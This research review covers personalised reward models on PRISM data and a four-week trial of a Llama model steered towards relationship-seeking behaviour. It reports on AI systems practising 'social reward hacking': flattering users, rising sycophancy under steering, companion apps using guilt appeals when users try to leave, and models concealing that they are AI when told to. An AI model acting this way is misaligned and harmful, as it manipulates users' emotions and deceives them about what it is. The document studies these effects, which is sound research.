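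Personalising does not always help that much. Zhang and colleagues also tested four rival methods, including the method in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which scores answers for each user with a weighted mixture of two basic reward functions. None of the four clearly beat the reward model that ignored the user. The best was ahead by 1.7 points with the smaller Llama and 1.1 with the larger, both within the margin of error. Using a larger shared model may help as much as personalising. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on pooled PRISM data predicted 64% of new users' choices, about three percentage points more than a model with half a billion parameters. That study divided the data differently, so its 64% is not directly comparable with the 60.2%.

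These accuracies are low even though participants usually rated some answers well above others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that the best and worst first answers in a typical PRISM conversation were 52 points apart. Some choices are probably unpredictable because people rate inconsistently.

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users rather than real people. Limits in PRISM's data can encourage this. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the original data did not suit a method that needs different people to judge the same prompts. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models, its overall ranking of them matched the participants'. It was much worse at predicting individual preferences. Even when it read a participant's real conversations,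 it identified that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 69% for people's own ratings.

### Demographics, written profiles or past ratings

Past ratings seem to predict a person's preferences best and demographics worst, with written summaries in between, although none of these experiments compares all three on equal terms. In PRISM-X, models whose prompt gave only facts such as age, gender and employment averaged a rating of 52. Those whose prompt also included a written summary of the person's preferences and past conversations averaged 59, roughly the same as the unmodified model. The model with the personal component, which learned directly from ratings, averaged 65.

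The comparison is unfair to written profiles because the prompted models gave shorter answers, which explains much of their penalty, and because they were small models that may make poor use of a description. The summaries also drew on past ratings, so the experiment compares ways of using that information as well as kinds of information. *Drift* raises the further difficulty that the profile a PRISM participant wrote may not match the tastes behind their ratings.

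A profile may work better if the model sees only the part relevant to the current request. In *EpiPersona*, a language model predicted PRISM participants' choices correctly 56.3% of the time with no information about the participants. General written profiles based on past choices raised this to 57.5% at best, while a description tailored to the current request raised it to 59.4%.

Two studies that did not use PRISM had similar results. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that giving a model the two values most relevant to a request worked better than giving it the person's demographics or full list of 19 values. The study measured whether the answers reflected the person's values, not whether the person liked the answers. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026), by Yoon, Park and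 colleagues, compared a short written profile with a handful of the user's most relevant past items. They worked about equally well for sorting news articles into a user's categories. Predictions of product ratings out of five were off by an average of 0.46 points with the profile and 0.29 with five past reviews.

Relying on past ratings requires users to do unpaid work to produce them, which Kirk and her co-authors listed among the risks in 2023. New users have no past ratings, so the personalised model in PRISM-X treats each of them as a generic user until it has data on them.

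### How current assistants personalise

Commercial assistants mostly personalise by adding text to the prompt. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, and Google's Gemini has a similar feature called "personal context". Memory systems add retrieved or summarised earlier conversations to the prompt. Replika and Character.AI let users customise the persona they talk to. Prompting did worst in PRISM-X, but Kirk and colleagues expect it to work better with the much larger models used in commercial products.

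Demand for personalisation seems to be growing. The share of returning PRISM participants whose written instructions asked for personalised guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Participants rated methods that let them state their preferences 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that inferred their preferences 53. Chat history, which memory features use, fell between the most and least acceptable methods. Participants found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

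## How AI companionship changes its users

### Preferences that shift with use

In their 2025 essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues questioned the assumption, made in tests of personalised models, that a user's preferences exist before the conversation and the model only has to discover them. In standard methods, people show a model what they want and then judge whether its answers provide it. Researchers usually assume that these wants are stable and independent of the model because this makes the problem easier to solve. But someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year may come to want different things from it, and may judge its answers more kindly, as people tend to do with advice from friends.

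Socioaffective alignment takes account of how a user and an AI system change each other socially and emotionally over time. The argument does not depend on AI having feelings, since a person who perceives a relationship will act on that perception. In close human relationships, each person's behaviour affects the other, neither person is replaceable, and past interactions shape later ones. Kirk and her co-authors expected relationships with chatbots to acquire more of these features as chatbots gained memory, adapted to their users and carried out tasks for them.

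They called the main danger "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A chatbot trained to earn high ratings or prolong conversations might similarly flatter its users or play on their emotions, even if nobody intended it to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion apps. All five used tactics such as guilt appeals when users tried to leave, and in an experiment these tactics kept people engaged longer. It is unclear whether the apps learned this behaviour in training or their makers designed it.

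The essay sets out three dilemmas. The first is whether a model should give users what they want now or sometimes refuse for their long-term good, as when a student asks for an answer but would learn more from a hint. The second is how people's choices can remain their own if the system advising them also shapes what they want. The third is how to balance AI companionship against human relationships. A companion that never disagrees may relieve loneliness but leave its user less able to handle conflict with other people.

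Kirk and her co-authors did not resolve these dilemmas and conceded that it is hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. A good teacher, for example, legitimately changes what a student wants.

They also pointed out that much of what researchers know about how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, and cited PRISM as an example. A single session can show whether people like a friendly answer, but not whether they would still like it a month later. Most PRISM participants who returned two years later stood by their original instructions, but those instructions were general, and nobody had assigned the participants to different kinds of chatbot in the meantime.

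### How the steering vector works

To study the effects of long use, Kirk needed models that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour and in as little else as possible. The resulting paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came out as a preprint on 1 December 2025 and doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. It uses a steering vector, a learned set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one trait.

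A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them to the next. Kirk and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and changed the activations *h* at layer 31 to

h + λv

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

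To learn *v*, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a warm answer and a distant one. A warm answer might include a joke or claim a similar experience. The training procedure adds *v* and rewards increases in the ratio of the warm answer's probability to the distant one's. Sometimes, at random, it subtracts *v* instead and rewards a shift towards the distant answer, so that one vector works in both directions. Training changes only *v*, not the model's own parameters.

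Steering gave the researchers better control of the dose than telling a model in its prompt to be friendly or formal would have. Raising λ by one increased an automated score for relationship-seeking by 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. Equivalent changes in prompt wording increased it by 0.8 points for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Steering was also harder for users to override than prompting. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, scores shifted by about four points for prompted models and by less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. That test used λ = ±1.5, a stronger dose than any in the main trial, so steering may have been less robust at weaker doses.

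In a calibration study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more sociable and human-like as λ rose, and did not rate it as significantly less coherent. But the vector also made the model agree with users more readily, and its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Participants in the main trial may therefore have been responding to agreement as well as friendliness.

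### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. Participants talked to the steered model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session, and those who returned answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In the four-week group, 91% of those who started the conversations continued until the final day, and dropout did not differ between conditions.

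The main analysis compared relationship-seeking versions of the model (λ above zero) with distant ones (λ below zero).

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful | No significant difference |
| User feels understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
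| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement shrank over repeated sessions. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session as people grew used to the friendly manner, while ratings of distant models rose by 0.19.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at parting rose by about two points a week across all conditions, while the feeling of being understood declined. Both changes were somewhat faster with relationship-seeking AI. Kirk and colleagues explain this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

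The evidence that relationship-seeking AI produced more attachment overall is stronger than the evidence that the gap widened over time. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values for the differences in trend were 0.045 for sadness and 0.021 for feeling understood, against a significance threshold of 0.05. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model. Growing dependence would more likely produce a steady rise, so the late jump could be ordinary regret at saying goodbye.

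Participants also earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, so their returning every day does not show that they wanted the conversations. Some may have been sorry to lose an easy paid task. But the pay was the same for every version of the model, so it cannot easily explain why people were sadder to part with relationship-seeking AI.

The researchers also measured behaviour directly by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then letting them either leave or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% said goodbye, and the rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and distant models overall. It was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models and also high for the coldest model. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards.

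Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people seemed to find the model's displays of emotion and claims of human experience excessive. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. The trial tested only five values of λ, so the location of the peak is approximate.

### Memory, beliefs and well-being

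Memory had little effect, although the essay predicted it would deepen relationships. Participants noticed it, scoring the model 84 out of 100 for remembering their conversations, compared with 33 when it had no memory. But memory did not make the model more likeable, engaging or helpful, or improve well-being. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious. The effects may have been weak because relationship-seeking models seemed more personal even when they remembered nothing. Akbulut and colleagues note that their five-day trial agrees with Kirk's on this point.

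At the end of the month, most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but those who had used relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. This difference did not appear among people who had only one session. The shift was small, about five points, though the conversations took at most ten minutes a day.

Participants in the trial knew that they were talking to an AI, which is not always clear in ordinary use. *RealityTest*, by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues including Kirk, studies this problem using 3,152 questions that about 750 people in 49 countries wrote to find out whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Only 31% of people asked directly when the situation was ambiguous. After a single instruction to conceal the truth, even the best models disclosed that they were AI less than 30% of the time, so a user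 who suspects the truth may not learn it by asking.

Relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood slightly more than distant AI straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. The estimated difference in longer-term emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects. This measure combined well-being, anxiety, depression and some aspects of loneliness. There was no significant effect on social health either. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

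These are averages for the general population, so they are weak evidence about people in crisis. The steered model was also much smaller than the leading systems of its time, which have since improved greatly. A more capable companion might be more useful, or harder to give up.

### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. For each person, they estimated one trend in how likeable and engaging the AI seemed, and another in how sad the person felt at parting from it.

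| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treated a fall in liking combined with a rise in sadness as a sign that dependency was forming. This pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people exposed to relationship-seeking AI and 21% of those exposed to distant AI. The gap of about 4.3 percentage points amounts to one extra person for every 23 exposed to relationship-seeking AI instead of distant AI. When people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI were compared with those who discussed policy with distant AI, the difference was one extra person for every 11.

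The one-in-23 result does not mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted, because the classification uses only the direction of the two trends. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly is in the same category as someone with large changes. Each person's trend in sadness is based on at most four weekly answers to a single question, the last given as the study was ending. The one-in-23 result also comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in risk. Its p-value was 0.025, which would be about 0.05, the usual borderline, in a two-sided test. The one-in-11 estimate has stronger statistical support (p = 0.002) but relies on the same rough classification.

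### Compared with using no AI

The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to go without AI, so the finding that well-being did not improve needs careful reading. If relationship-seeking and distant models had both made people happier by the same amount, the difference between them would still have been zero.

After a month of emotional conversations, people had about the same emotional health as those who had a single session, while people who spent the month debating policy had slightly better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may use up time without doing direct harm. But they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of daily sessions, and those who agree to a month may differ from those who agree to one session, even after adjustment for their well-being at the start.

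*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which Kirk co-wrote, reports an earlier AISI trial that also found no lasting benefit from discussing personal problems with a chatbot. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. The personal conversations left people feeling slightly worse than the control group at first, but there was no difference by the follow-up. Giving the model personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 74% to 78% and slightly improved well-being, but not beyond the control group's level.

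Other trials have found benefits, mostly by comparing AI with no treatment or with solitary activities. In experiments by De Freitas and co-authors, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief continued over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which a companion app designed for wellness improved students' well-being compared with students who did not receive it. These findings are compatible with Kirk's, because a chatbot may be better than nothing for a lonely person even if making it friendlier adds no lasting benefit.

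In another trial that De Freitas reviews, texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. But the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of harm from a three-week US trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI. Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent no less time with other people. They also felt increasingly understood by the AI, whereas in Kirk's trial that feeling declined. The difference may be due to the topics, the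 models or how often people talked, which was every other day in the US trial. Since Kirk's steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, some of the effects she attributes to relationship-seeking could come from the AI agreeing with its users.

Surveys cover longer periods but are weaker evidence about causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users completed the second survey. People who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the app more, and a statistical model cannot fully rule this out.

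### What first impressions teach a model

The results on engagement matter for chatbot training because developers who ask people to compare answers in a single session measure the appeal of relationship-seeking AI when it is highest. A reward model trained on those choices would favour a friendly manner more than users would after a month. Recruiting a broader group of raters, as PRISM did, would not correct this, because the error comes from when people give their ratings.

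Ibrahim and colleagues found that such choices can favour sycophancy too. They let 500 people briefly try all three of their AI versions, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did more often said it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging version more often praised the objectivity of its advice.

Kirk and colleagues also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched the steered Llama at about λ = 0.28, slightly closer to the most engaging dose (0.5) than to the unsteered model (0).

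Training on first impressions could explain the trend, but the test does not show this, because it measured only how the models behaved. Companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose. Developers could measure how much first impressions mislead them by having the same people use one model for several weeks and comparing their early and later ratings.
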